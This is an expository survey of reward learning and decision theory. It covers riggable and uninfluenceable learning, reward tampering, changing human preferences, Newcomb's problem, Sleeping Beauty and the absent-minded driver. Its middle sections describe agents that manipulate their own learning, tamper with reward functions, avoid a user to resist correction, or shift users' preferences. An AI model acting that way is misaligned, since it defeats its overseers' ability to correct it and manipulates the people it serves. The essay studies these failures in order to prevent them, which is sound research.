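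With the beliefs-on-arrival version, the score of each step is settled when the step happens. We can define

$$\bar R(h_s)=\sum_R \rho(R\mid h_s)\,R(h_s),$$

which is an ordinary reward function, since it depends only on the history up to that step. Later beliefs can't change past rewards, so they cancel, and the robot keeps its plans. But it can collect full reward for both jobs by changing its beliefs before each one. With the levers back in their original squares, it visits the cooking lever, cooks the pizzas, visits the washing lever and cleans the mud. Nine turns cost 0.45, so its total is $1+0.5-0.45=1.05$.

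When this robot switches off, it is certain that only washing is worth doing, and its history is worth 0.05 by that standard. The robot is consistent over time, but it isn't using the levers to find out what to do.

### When the past cancels

At time $t$ the agent knows its past steps, so the only unknown in their score is what it will finally believe. The past part of the full-history value is therefore

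$$\sum_R E_\pi\big[\rho(R\mid h_T)\,\big|\,I_t\big]\sum_{s<t}R(h_s).$$

The second sum is the same for every policy. If no policy can change the agent's expected final beliefs, the learning process is called unriggable, and the first factor is also the same for every policy. The past part is then a constant, so it cancels when the agent compares policies, just as it does with a fixed reward function.

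If the agent can steer its learning, the expected past reward differs between policies. With two reward functions, the difference is the change in the expected final probability of one function, multiplied by how much higher the past reward is under that function than under the other. The robot that has cooked and returned to the centre has a past reward of 0.9 under the cooking function and −0.1 under the washing function. Raising the probability of the cooking function from 1/2 to 1 therefore adds 0.5 to the robot's expected past reward.

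| Plan from the centre, after cooking | Past part | Future part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the cooking lever and stop | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Clean the mud and stop | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Visit the washing lever, clean the mud and stop | −0.1 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The future part ranks the three plans in the reverse order of the total. A learning program that credited each action only with later rewards would rank them in the same wrong order, because the entire benefit of visiting the cooking lever comes from the new score for the pizzas.

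Now an owner replaces the levers, standing where the cooking lever was and equally likely to want either job. Asking the owner will change the robot's past score to 0.9 or −0.1, which averages 0.4, the same as if it doesn't ask. Since the robot can't raise its past score on average, it can choose by future reward alone. Cleaning the mud at once is best, for a total of 0.6. The answer would matter only if it helped the robot decide what to do next, and here the trip would lose more reward than the answer would add on average.

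Unriggable learning also makes two of the other versions equivalent to the full-history one. The future-only version differs from it by a constant at each time, so an agent that ignores the past no longer abandons its plans. The beliefs-on-arrival version gives the same expected future score, because the agent's beliefs when a reward arrives are the average of its possible final beliefs. The scores can still differ in a particular history. For example, pizzas that the robot cooks before asking count for 0.5 by its beliefs on arrival, and for 1 or 0 by its final beliefs.

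For past rewards to cancel, the agent's expected final beliefs must be the same under different policies. It isn't enough for its beliefs to change only on news. Suppose a robot that intends to visit the cooking lever reasons that it will end up believing the cooking reward is correct, and so believes it already. Under any fixed policy, its beliefs are then a martingale, so their expected value stays constant over time. But a robot that intends to visit the washing lever starts with the opposite belief and gives the same pizzas a score of 0.

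When learning is riggable, counting past rewards and ignoring them both cause problems. A robot that counts them visits the cooking lever to justify having cooked. If it had switched off straight after cooking, it would have scored 0.95 instead of 0.8 under the cooking function, and −0.05 instead of −0.2 under the washing function, so the visit lowers its score by 0.15 whichever function is correct. A robot that ignores past rewards has no reason to justify what it has done, but it still has a reason to steer its learning so that its beliefs suit what it is about to do. It also abandons its own plans.

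*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the underlying conflict between learning future values and following current ones. An agent that acts on its current values has a motive to manipulate the process that selects its later ones. The paper also presents an "indifferent" agent without this motive. The later work puts conditions on the learning process itself.

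### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the exact definition of unriggable learning. Let

$$e(h_T)=\sum_R \rho(R\mid h_T)\,R$$

be the average of the reward functions, weighted by the agent's final beliefs. Learning is unriggable if, after any history so far, the expected value of $e(h_T)$ is the same under every policy. *Learning and manipulating learning* relates this to the conservation of expected evidence, the principle that an agent can't expect new evidence to push its beliefs in a direction it knows beforehand. The definition concerns the average reward function instead of each separate probability, which makes it slightly weaker than a condition on beliefs. It is still enough for the past to cancel, because the past part depends on the agent's final beliefs only through this average.

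Uninfluenceable learning is a stronger condition. It requires the correct reward function to depend on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. If $\mu$ is a possible environment and $\eta(R\mid\mu)$ is the probability that $R$ is correct in it, then the agent's final beliefs must satisfy

$$\rho(R\mid h_T)=\sum_\mu \eta(R\mid \mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_T).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about its environment, but not which environment it is in, so its expected final beliefs about the environment always equal its present beliefs.

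Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 if that is the correct career, and being a doctor gives 1 if that is the correct one. The type of learning depends on what the child knows about the parents.

If the parents are sure to agree, and are equally likely to favour either career, the learning is uninfluenceable. Their shared opinion is a fact about the world, and the child can discover it by asking either of them.

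If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the learning is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

If each parent is independently equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the learning is unriggable, because the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent. But it isn't uninfluenceable. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child in that world would become certain that banking is correct after asking the mother, but certain that it isn't after asking the father, so no fact about that world can settle which career is correct.

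An agent can still manipulate learning that is only unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program normally gets 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions, so that it gets 1 if its own side loses. Whether or not it swaps them, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the learning is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program swaps them and then plays to lose.

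Past rewards cancel in this case even though the learning has gone wrong. Past events are the same however the coin lands, so their expected score depends only on the average reward function, which the swap doesn't change. Future moves can depend on the result of the toss, so their expected score also depends on which reward function goes with which side of the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the two conditions are nearly equivalent if we allow enough possible environments and reward functions. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the agent the same average reward function after every complete history, in a world that looks the same to it, so the agent behaves identically under both. But the reward functions in the new process can be strange. In the example with two independent parents, let $R_B$ be the banker's reward function and $R_D$ the doctor's.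 If both parents would say "banker", the correct function becomes $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$. If both would say "doctor", it becomes $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$, and if they disagree, it is the average of $R_B$ and $R_D$. A child who hears "banker" from the mother thinks the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average over these two cases is exactly $R_B$.

The mathematics is correct, but a parent who says "banker" doesn't mean that success as a doctor should count against the child. The equivalence concerns only the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the agent has learned what anyone intended.

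*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* also describes unriggable but influenceable learning processes as unstable, because they generally become riggable when the agent can gain extra information. If the child with two independent parents overhears that the mother favours banking, asking her will make banking certain, while asking the father still gives an even chance. The child can now steer the result by choosing whom to ask, although the rule for accepting an answer hasn't changed.

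The robot that visited the cooking lever lost reward under both functions, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a general result about losses like this. In their definition, a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if, after some history, every possible outcome of another policy is better than every possible outcome of this one, under every reward function the agent might learn. The best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. The best policy for a riggable process might not do so with the original reward functions, but there is always a way to relabel the functions, while preserving their averages, so that the best policy does.

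In the example, the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother costs 1 under both reward functions. The child asks the mother and gets $10-1=9$, instead of the 1 it would get by asking the father. But the child would have done better under either function alone by asking the father.

### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write the instruction itself. If we instead tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written if we had never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because its own message is not evidence of what that person would have written.

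More formally, the designers choose a default policy. For each possible environment, they work out which histories this policy would produce and what the agent would believe at the end. They use those beliefs as the probabilities of the reward functions in that environment. The agent can follow any policy, but the correct reward function depends on what would have happened under the default.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this with a program that learned to move around a small grid. The father stood one square west of the start and the mother two squares east. Money to the north was worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south was worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn reduced the reward by 0.1. A standard agent adopted the first answer it heard and stayed undecided if it didn't ask. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to go to the mother, so the correct career was whatever she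 would say. The scores in the table are based on her answer for both agents.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both agents know what the mother would say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, but the standard agent first walks over to ask her, because only hearing the answer can change its beliefs. In the second row, the standard agent avoids both parents and takes the money. It could predict that either parent would tell it to be a doctor, but by staying undecided it can value the money at half of 10 and expect a score of 4.9.

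In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects a score of 5.2, higher than the counterfactual agent's 5.0, but half the time the mother would have disagreed with him. The 2.45 shows what happens when designers want an agent to follow one person's judgement but let it pick someone more convenient. It doesn't show that the mother gives better advice, because the comparison treats her answer as correct.

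A learning process can be uninfluenceable and still be bad. A robot that never learns anything can't influence its learning, and neither can one that finds out what its owner wants and then does the opposite. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. So designers who want to rule out steering completely have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

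### Agents that expect their reward function to change

A user may want to correct an agent's reward function after switching it on. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask when an agent would have a reason to interfere with such a correction. In their example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on tiles that directly change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

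| Agent | How it scores future events | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the function in force when each reward arrives | Makes both rewards positive and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, plans for changes | By its present function, expecting later selves to follow theirs | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Current function, ignores changes | By its present function, as if later selves would share it | Leaves the tiles alone, lets the user correct it, and gathers diamonds |
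| Direct learner | By the function the user intends, with corrections as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible and gathers diamonds |

The standard agent uses the same rule as Armstrong's beliefs-on-arrival robot and exploits it in the same way. Past rewards don't affect any of the four agents' decisions, but the reasons differ. The standard agent's past rewards are fixed when they arrive. An agent that uses its current reward function can't change how that function scores the past. The direct learner may rescore its past when it hears from the user, but its learning is uninfluenceable, so the past's expected score is the same under every policy.

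The second and third agents differ in the same way as the sophisticated and naive agents in Lattimore and Hutter's example. Foresight usually helped an agent protect its original aims in that example, and it does so here too, but here the original aim is a mistake. Because the naive agent doesn't consider how the user's correction will change its later choices, it doesn't resist the correction.

The drawback is that the naive agent may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and, after a correction, several more removing them. It also won't protect its reward function from accidental changes, whereas the sophisticated agent would. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two agents depends on whether it is more important to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. They suggest that some common learning methods may already favour one type. Variants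 of Sarsa, which estimates the value of the policy the program actually follows, may plan for changes. Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting optimally from the next step on, may ignore them.

Their argument that the naive agent has no reason to influence its reward function requires two assumptions. First, the function must not directly affect the rest of the world. If people can see the function, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Second, the rewards must depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has at the time. To show that the sophisticated agent wants only to preserve its function, they also assume that the function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might provoke a correction to see how the user reacts.

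The direct learner can plan ahead for a correction without resisting it, which makes it more attractive than either current-function agent. But its designers have to specify how the user's corrections relate to what the user wants, since the agent never observes the intended reward and can't check this. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a good correction as uninformative. The agent may also go too far to get information, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Neither of Armstrong's conditions rules this out, because the agent isn't steering its beliefs towards a convenient answer.

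### Whose standard should judge a history?

All these proposals assume that some reward function is correct, or at least that someone intends one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider people whose preferences really change, sometimes because of the system meant to serve them. If a person's preferences have changed, a better estimate of them won't settle how to score the past.

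In this model, a person has a cognitive state at each step, which includes anything that affects how they judge events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's state. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under the reward function of every state the person could reach.

Their example is Bob, who doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. The original Bob assigns each exposure a reward of −100, and the converted Bob assigns it 100. If the system exposes him three times in a row, the total reward depends on which Bob's standard we use.

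| Standard | First exposure | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| His preferences at each step | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| His final preferences | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, it accepts one bad reward to give him preferences that are easy to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly use this standard. Shortening such a system's planning horizon can remove its incentive to convert Bob, but it can create incentives for other kinds of influence. If the system instead scores every step by his final preferences, even the first exposure counts as a benefit, because converting him also changes how that exposure is scored. In Armstrong's terms this is riggable, since the system's actions determine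 which of Bob's preferences are used to score them.

The initial standard protects Bob here, but it would also protect the preferences of someone who began as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their other example is Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences may encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

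A designer could try Armstrong's counterfactual method, which uses the preferences a person would have had without the system. This would stop the system from gaining by converting Bob, and it would let Charlie's preferences develop as they would have anyway. But the method gives the wrong answer when someone wants help to change. If Charlie would never have questioned his unhealthy thoughts on his own, then by this standard a chatbot that helped him question them would make his life worse.

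Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose a standard and found that each one either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious, in many settings treating inaction as the only acceptable behaviour. They also point out that we can't always identify the right standard from the mathematics. If Bob's numbers stayed the same but the influence introduced him to something worthwhile, many people would side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

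More recent work describes the same difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training AI systems with people's judgements, notes that human preferences drift constantly, whereas a typical reward model compresses them into a single scalar function. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how a system may change people, rather than relying on the reward alone. The system estimates a person's wellbeing over the whole history and tries to improve it, using only policies that the person's meta-preferences allow. Meta-preferences are preferences about how one's own preferences may change, including how far a system may shift them and whether it may set short-term wants against longer-term values.

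This could rule out converting Bob before anyone has to decide how the converted Bob's opinion should count. It could also let a chatbot help Charlie if he wants to change how he thinks. But meta-preferences can change too. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who, because of her health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Both the request and its withdrawal are meta-preferences. If the assistant always follows the latest one, it may have a reason to talk her out of the first, but if it always follows the earliest, she can never withdraw her request.

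## Can a choice be evidence about rewards already received?

Past rewards don't affect a decision when the agent expects the same past whichever option it chooses. This condition can fail even if the agent can't change its past, because its choice can be evidence about what has already happened. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to choose one option over another.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, described here as in Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

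Evidential decision theorists evaluate an act by what it indicates. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the box is full, so they take only that box. Causal decision theorists evaluate an act by what it causes. Their choice can no longer fill or empty the box, so they take both boxes and are $1,000 better off than if they had left the transparent one.

To put the million in the past, suppose the predictor paid it into your bank account yesterday and you haven't seen a statement. Today you can take $1,000 or leave it. The predictor paid you only if it expected you to leave the $1,000, and it is right 99% of the time. The evidential value of an option $a$ is our earlier $V_t(a)$, which conditions every expected reward, past or future, on the choice of $a$. Yesterday's expected reward is $990,000 if you leave the $1,000 and $10,000 if you take it, so the past part varies with the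 option. For the causal value, let $k$ be a hypothesis about everything your choice doesn't affect, including what is already in your account. Then

$$V_t^C(a)=\sum_k P(k\mid I_t)\sum_s w(s,t)\,E[r_s\mid k,a].$$

If causes never act backwards, $k$ already settles every past reward, so the past part is the same for both options. As *Can you control the past?* explains, the causal theorist assigns a probability $p$ to the box being full and uses the same $p$ for both options. With a past weight of $w$, leaving the money is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,wp$ and taking it is worth 1,000 more.

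The causal agent therefore takes the $1,000 whatever weight $w$ it gives past rewards. The evidential agent leaves it if $980{,}000\,w$ is more than 1,000, that is, if $w$ is above about 0.001. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that Newcomb cases favour the causal theory but that Arif Ahmed's examples favour the evidential one. Kment concludes that we need a new account to get all of them right.

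### Tarsney's choice between past and future pain

In *Thank goodness that's Newcomb*, Tarsney (2017) uses a case of this kind to argue that future bias can affect which actions are rational, not only which attitudes are. The agent in his case must choose between a greater pain in the past and a lesser pain in the future. The alien story in *Future bias in action* adapts his thought experiment, with a time traveller who carries the person's choice back to the past.

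We can remove the time traveller and suppose that the aliens merely predict the choice, with 99% accuracy. They have given their captive 10,000 shocks if they predicted that she would accept one more, and 10,100 if they predicted that she would refuse. She has lost count. If she accepts, she should expect to have had 10,001 past shocks, and if she refuses, 10,099. With each shock a reward of −1, the evidential values are

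$$V(\text{accept})=-10{,}001w-1,\qquad V(\text{refuse})=-10{,}099w.$$

She accepts if $98w>1$.

| Agent | Aliens only predict | A time traveller reports her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Accepts if $w>1/98$ | Accepts if $w>1/100$ |
| Causal | Refuses whatever $w$ is | Accepts if $w>1/100$ |

So a past weight can determine what an agent does even if the agent is risk neutral, whereas the past weight of Dougherty's patient affected which pills she took only because she was risk averse.

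A causal theorist will answer that the aliens finished their work before the captive chose. Whether they gave her 10,000 shocks or 10,100, accepting adds one. People who accept do leave with fewer shocks on average, but only because the aliens had already shocked them less, and each of them could have avoided the last shock by refusing. On this view, past weights have no practical role in Tarsney's case unless the choice causes the earlier shocks. In the time-travel version it does, so the causal theorist has to agree that past weights matter there. The claim that past weights never affect a risk-neutral agent's actions therefore requires both that the agent should judge its options by their effects and that effects never come before their causes.

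Tarsney also argues that his case blocks the popular defence that future bias is a useful heuristic because we can't affect the past. The other standard defence appeals to the passage of time, so he argues that if the heuristic defence fails, philosophers who deny that time passes may have to substantially revise their attitudes to past and future experience. But a heuristic can be useful even if it fails in rare cases, and cases like his, in which an alien predicts someone's choice, are rare. His argument is stronger against someone who thinks the bias is correct even when past pain depends on what we do now.

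The evidential agent faces its own difficulty if the captive can find out how many shocks she has had. Once she knows the number, her choice is no further evidence about it, so she refuses the last shock whether the number is 10,000 or 10,100. But if she gives past shocks full weight, she prefers to accept before she knows. Asking for the number is then bad news, because it means that she will refuse and that the aliens probably predicted this. She expects 10,099 shocks in total if she asks and 10,002 if she doesn't, so she would endure up to 97 extra shocks to avoid being told. Her preferences are therefore dynamically inconsistent, even though the weights she gives to shocks never change.

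### Betting without knowing the day

A choice can be evidence about rewards already received, even without predictors or time travellers, if the agent can forget its own decisions. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of imperfect recall. A prospector who knows that it is day 2 but has forgotten what she did on day 1 is forgetful. An agent is absent-minded if it can't remember whether it has already made a decision.

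The best-known absent-minded agent is Sleeping Beauty. Conitzer (2015) describes Adam Elga's standard version in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday and, only if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't remember any earlier waking and cannot tell what day it is.

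When Beauty wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers say 1/2, because she was sure to wake either way and so has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders say 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads.

Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a ticket that costs $x$ and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. She buys one ticket on heads and two on tails. Each ticket is settled on the day she buys it, so on Tuesday, Monday's profit or loss is a past reward whose size she doesn't know. On Sunday, a plan to buy every ticket is worth

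$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)=1-\tfrac32x,$$

which is positive if $x$ is below 2/3.

Now suppose she has just woken and is a thirder. She gives probability 1/3 to each of the three possible wakings: Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails. If she is a causal decision theorist, she considers only the ticket in front of her, since buying it has no effect on the other. It is worth

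$$\tfrac13(-x)+\tfrac23(1-x)=\tfrac23-x,$$

so her limit is again 2/3.

If she is an evidential decision theorist, she reasons that she has the same information at every waking and will make the same choice each time. On tails, buying this ticket means that she buys two. If she counts both, buying is worth

$$\tfrac13(-x)+\tfrac23\cdot 2(1-x)=\tfrac43-\tfrac53x,$$

and her limit is 4/5. At a price of 0.75, for example, she buys, although on Sunday she would have expected to lose 0.125 by doing so.

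An evidential thirder who ignores tickets that are already settled counts two tickets if it is Monday after tails, but only one if it is Tuesday. Buying is then worth

$$\tfrac13(-x)+\tfrac13\cdot 2(1-x)+\tfrac13(1-x)=1-\tfrac43x,$$

which makes her limit 3/4. This figure is our own arithmetic, not a result from the literature on Sleeping Beauty. With a past weight of $w$, the same method gives a limit of $(3+w)/(4+w)$. Disregarding the past brings her closer to Sunday's limit of 2/3 but doesn't get her there, because on Monday she still counts Tuesday's ticket.

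For a halfer, the probabilities of the three wakings are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. An evidential halfer who counts every ticket values buying at

$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12\cdot2(1-x)=1-\tfrac32x,$$

exactly as she did on Sunday, so her limit returns to 2/3. The other halfer limits follow in the same way.

| How Beauty decides | Thirder's limit | Halfer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Evidential, counts all tickets | 4/5 | 2/3 |
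| Evidential, ignores settled tickets | 3/4 | 3/5 |

### Sure losses

A Beauty whose limit differs from 2/3 can lose money to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock designed one against halfers, and Conitzer describes it. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. At each waking, she pays 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and gains 10, for a net loss of 5. If it lands tails, she gains 15 and loses 10 twice, which is also a net loss of 5.

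A causal halfer is indifferent to each of these bets and would accept them all if the terms were slightly better. An evidential halfer refuses the waking bet because she expects to gain 10 on heads but lose 20 on tails.

The evidential thirder has a different weakness. She buys tails tickets at 0.75, and on Sunday a bookie can also sell her a bet that costs 0.60 and pays 1.25 on heads, because it is slightly in her favour. On heads she gains 0.65 from this bet and loses 0.75 on her one ticket. On tails she loses 0.60 on the bet and gains 0.25 on each of her two tickets, so she loses 0.10 either way.

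Rachael Briggs, in "Putting a Value on Beauty" (2010), argues that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books. According to Conitzer, the argument rests on the fact that they accept the same bets. Let $N_W$ be the number of times Beauty wakes in a possible world $W$, $C(W)$ the halfer's probability for that world, and $X_W$ what one bet earns there. Both agents accept a bet when

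$$\sum_W C(W)\,N_W\,X_W>0.$$

The causal thirder multiplies by $N_W$ because she gives more probability to worlds where she wakes more often. The evidential halfer multiplies by it because she takes herself to be accepting that many bets. The evidential thirder multiplies by it twice, once for each reason, so with tickets she gives tails four times the weight of heads, and her limit is 4/5. The causal halfer has neither reason, so she doesn't multiply by it.

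An evidential halfer gets the right factor only if she counts bets that are already settled. Suppose she gives them no weight, and a bookie offers her a ticket at each waking that costs 0.38 and pays 1 on heads. She values buying at

$$\tfrac12(0.62)-\tfrac14(0.76)-\tfrac14(0.38)=0.025,$$

so she buys. If the bookie has also sold her a bet on Sunday that costs 0.68 and pays 1.38 on tails, she loses 0.06 whichever way the coin lands. By the same arithmetic, her limit for a heads ticket is $2/(5+w)$, which is above the correct 1/3 for any past weight below 1. So a past weight below 1 can cost a forgetful evidential agent money for certain, even if she is neutral about risk.

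These results don't settle what Beauty should believe, because each side can choose a decision theory that suits its answer. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* objects to using evidential decision theory to defend the halfer. In its example, an evidential halfer turns down a bet that gains $60 on heads and loses $80 in total on tails, because its expected value to her is −$10. The post argues that this figure measures only how good or bad the news of betting would be, whereas a rational choice depends on what betting would cause. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends halfers, argues instead that causal decision theory is unsuitable for Beauty's problem.

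### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Conitzer looks for a case where halfers and thirders agree about the probabilities, so that any mistake must lie in the decision theory. In his version, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. When Beauty wakes in a white room, it could be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Both camps should give each possibility a probability of 1/3.

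On Sunday, a bookie offers a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands grey. At each waking in a white or black room, he offers another bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if that coin lands the other way.

| Monday | Tuesday | Sunday bet | Waking bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | +9, +9 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | +9, +9 | −2 |
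| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

Everyone accepts the Sunday bet, because its expected payout is 21. A causal Beauty then refuses the waking bets, because in a white room the expected payout is $\tfrac23\cdot33=22$, less than the price of 24. An evidential Beauty takes accepting in a white room as strong evidence that she also accepts in a black one. She calculates

$$\tfrac23\cdot18-\tfrac13\cdot24=4,$$

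so she accepts and is sure to lose 2. Ignoring settled bets doesn't save her. It removes 9 from the case where it is Tuesday, which lowers the value from 4 to 1, but she still accepts.

She goes wrong because the white room has ruled out black followed by grey, the only sequence in which accepting in a black room loses money. She therefore counts the profits of her black-room policy but not its losses. Briggs's argument doesn't cover this case because it assumes that Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes.

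An evidential theorist could avoid the loss by denying that a choice in a white room is evidence about choices in black rooms. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if we see someone being kind to a person on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. He adds that we could stipulate that a neurological examination has shown Beauty that room colour has no effect on how she decides.

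Conitzer also argues that the problem can arise without memory loss. Two psychological twins with a shared bank account, one woken for the white rooms and one for the black, would make the same losing bets if they couldn't communicate. He is more cautious about this case, since a guaranteed loss is weaker evidence of irrationality in two people than in one. The Dutch book against a single Beauty is harder to dismiss. The bookie needs no information that she lacks, since he can go to sleep and lose his memory exactly as she does, and she accepts the bets even if she knows his whole strategy.

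### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's absent-minded driver (1997) is a similar problem without a coin or a bookie. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) uses a version in which a driver gets home only by turning off at the second exit. The exits look alike, and she can't remember whether she has already passed one. She leaves too early if she always turns and misses her exit if she always continues, so her best plan is to choose at random. If she continues with probability $p$ at each exit, she gets home with probability $p(1-p)$, which has a maximum of 1/4 at $p=1/2$.

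Now she sees an exit. Under her plan she always reaches the first exit and reaches the second half the time, so she might give probability 2/3 to being at the first. If she reconsiders $p$ for the whole trip and holds that belief fixed, her chance of getting home seems to be

$$\tfrac23\,p(1-p)+\tfrac13(1-p)=\tfrac13(1-p)(1+2p).$$

This is highest at $p=1/4$, so she seems to have a reason to abandon her plan, although her goal hasn't changed and she knew from the start that she would see an exit. If she acted on this reasoning at every exit, she would get home with probability only 3/16. Allowing her belief about where she is to change with $p$ doesn't solve the problem, because the best $p$ is then about 0.41.

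One response is that the problem lies in the formal model. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) points out that the story of a forgetful driver isn't contradictory in itself. It separates the story from the usual model, in which one path twice crosses the same information set, a group of decision points that the agent can't tell apart. But a better model would still need a rule for what the driver should do at an exit.

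Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued in 1997 for the causal approach, in which she controls only the exit in front of her and holds her behaviour at the other exit fixed at $p=1/2$. Continuing gets her home if this is the first exit and she turns at the next, which has probability $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac13$. Turning gets her home if this is the second exit, which also has probability 1/3. Since the two probabilities are equal, she has no reason to depart from her plan, and the conflict disappears.

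The conflict also disappears if she treats her choice as settling what she does at both exits but, like a halfer, doesn't give extra probability to trips on which she sees more exits. She then values the whole trip at $p(1-p)$, as she did before setting out. Conitzer notes that Wolfgang Schwarz's work on the driver, like Briggs's, supports pairing causal decision theory with the thirder view and evidential decision theory with the halfer view.

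The causal approach doesn't always lead to the best plan. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that every game with imperfect recall has a causal equilibrium, where the agent has no reason to change its action at any one point if its behaviour elsewhere stays fixed. But some equilibria can give less reward than others. Suppose Beauty wakes on both days and presses a button each time. She receives 2 if she presses left on both days, 1 if she presses right on both days, and nothing otherwise. If she expects to press right on the other day, pressing left now would reduce her reward from 1 to 0, so a causal Beauty may settle on right. An evidential Beauty chooses left, because she expects to do the same both times.

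*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether a causal agent can justify the plan that was best in advance by adjusting her beliefs about where she is. In the button example, she can justify pressing left if she already expects to press left on the other day. But if she expects to press right on the other day, no belief about which day it is will lead her to press left.

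Armstrong (2011) proposes an anthropic decision theory built on "self-confirming linkings". These are beliefs about how an agent's decisions are related, and they come true when the agent acts on them. If Beauty believes that her two presses will match, she presses left on both days, and they do match. Armstrong claims only that agents who follow this theory can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory.

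A more direct solution is for the agent to choose a policy before the problem begins and follow it, whatever it later believes about where it is. Beauty then pays up to 2/3 for a tails ticket, refuses the waking bets in the coloured rooms and presses left on both days, while the driver keeps to $p=1/2$. The agent shocked by the aliens also has no reason to avoid learning how many shocks she has had. But if she gives past shocks full weight, her best policy is to accept the last one however many she has had. She will accept it even after learning that the number is exactly 10,000, when refusing would spare her a shock and change nothing else.
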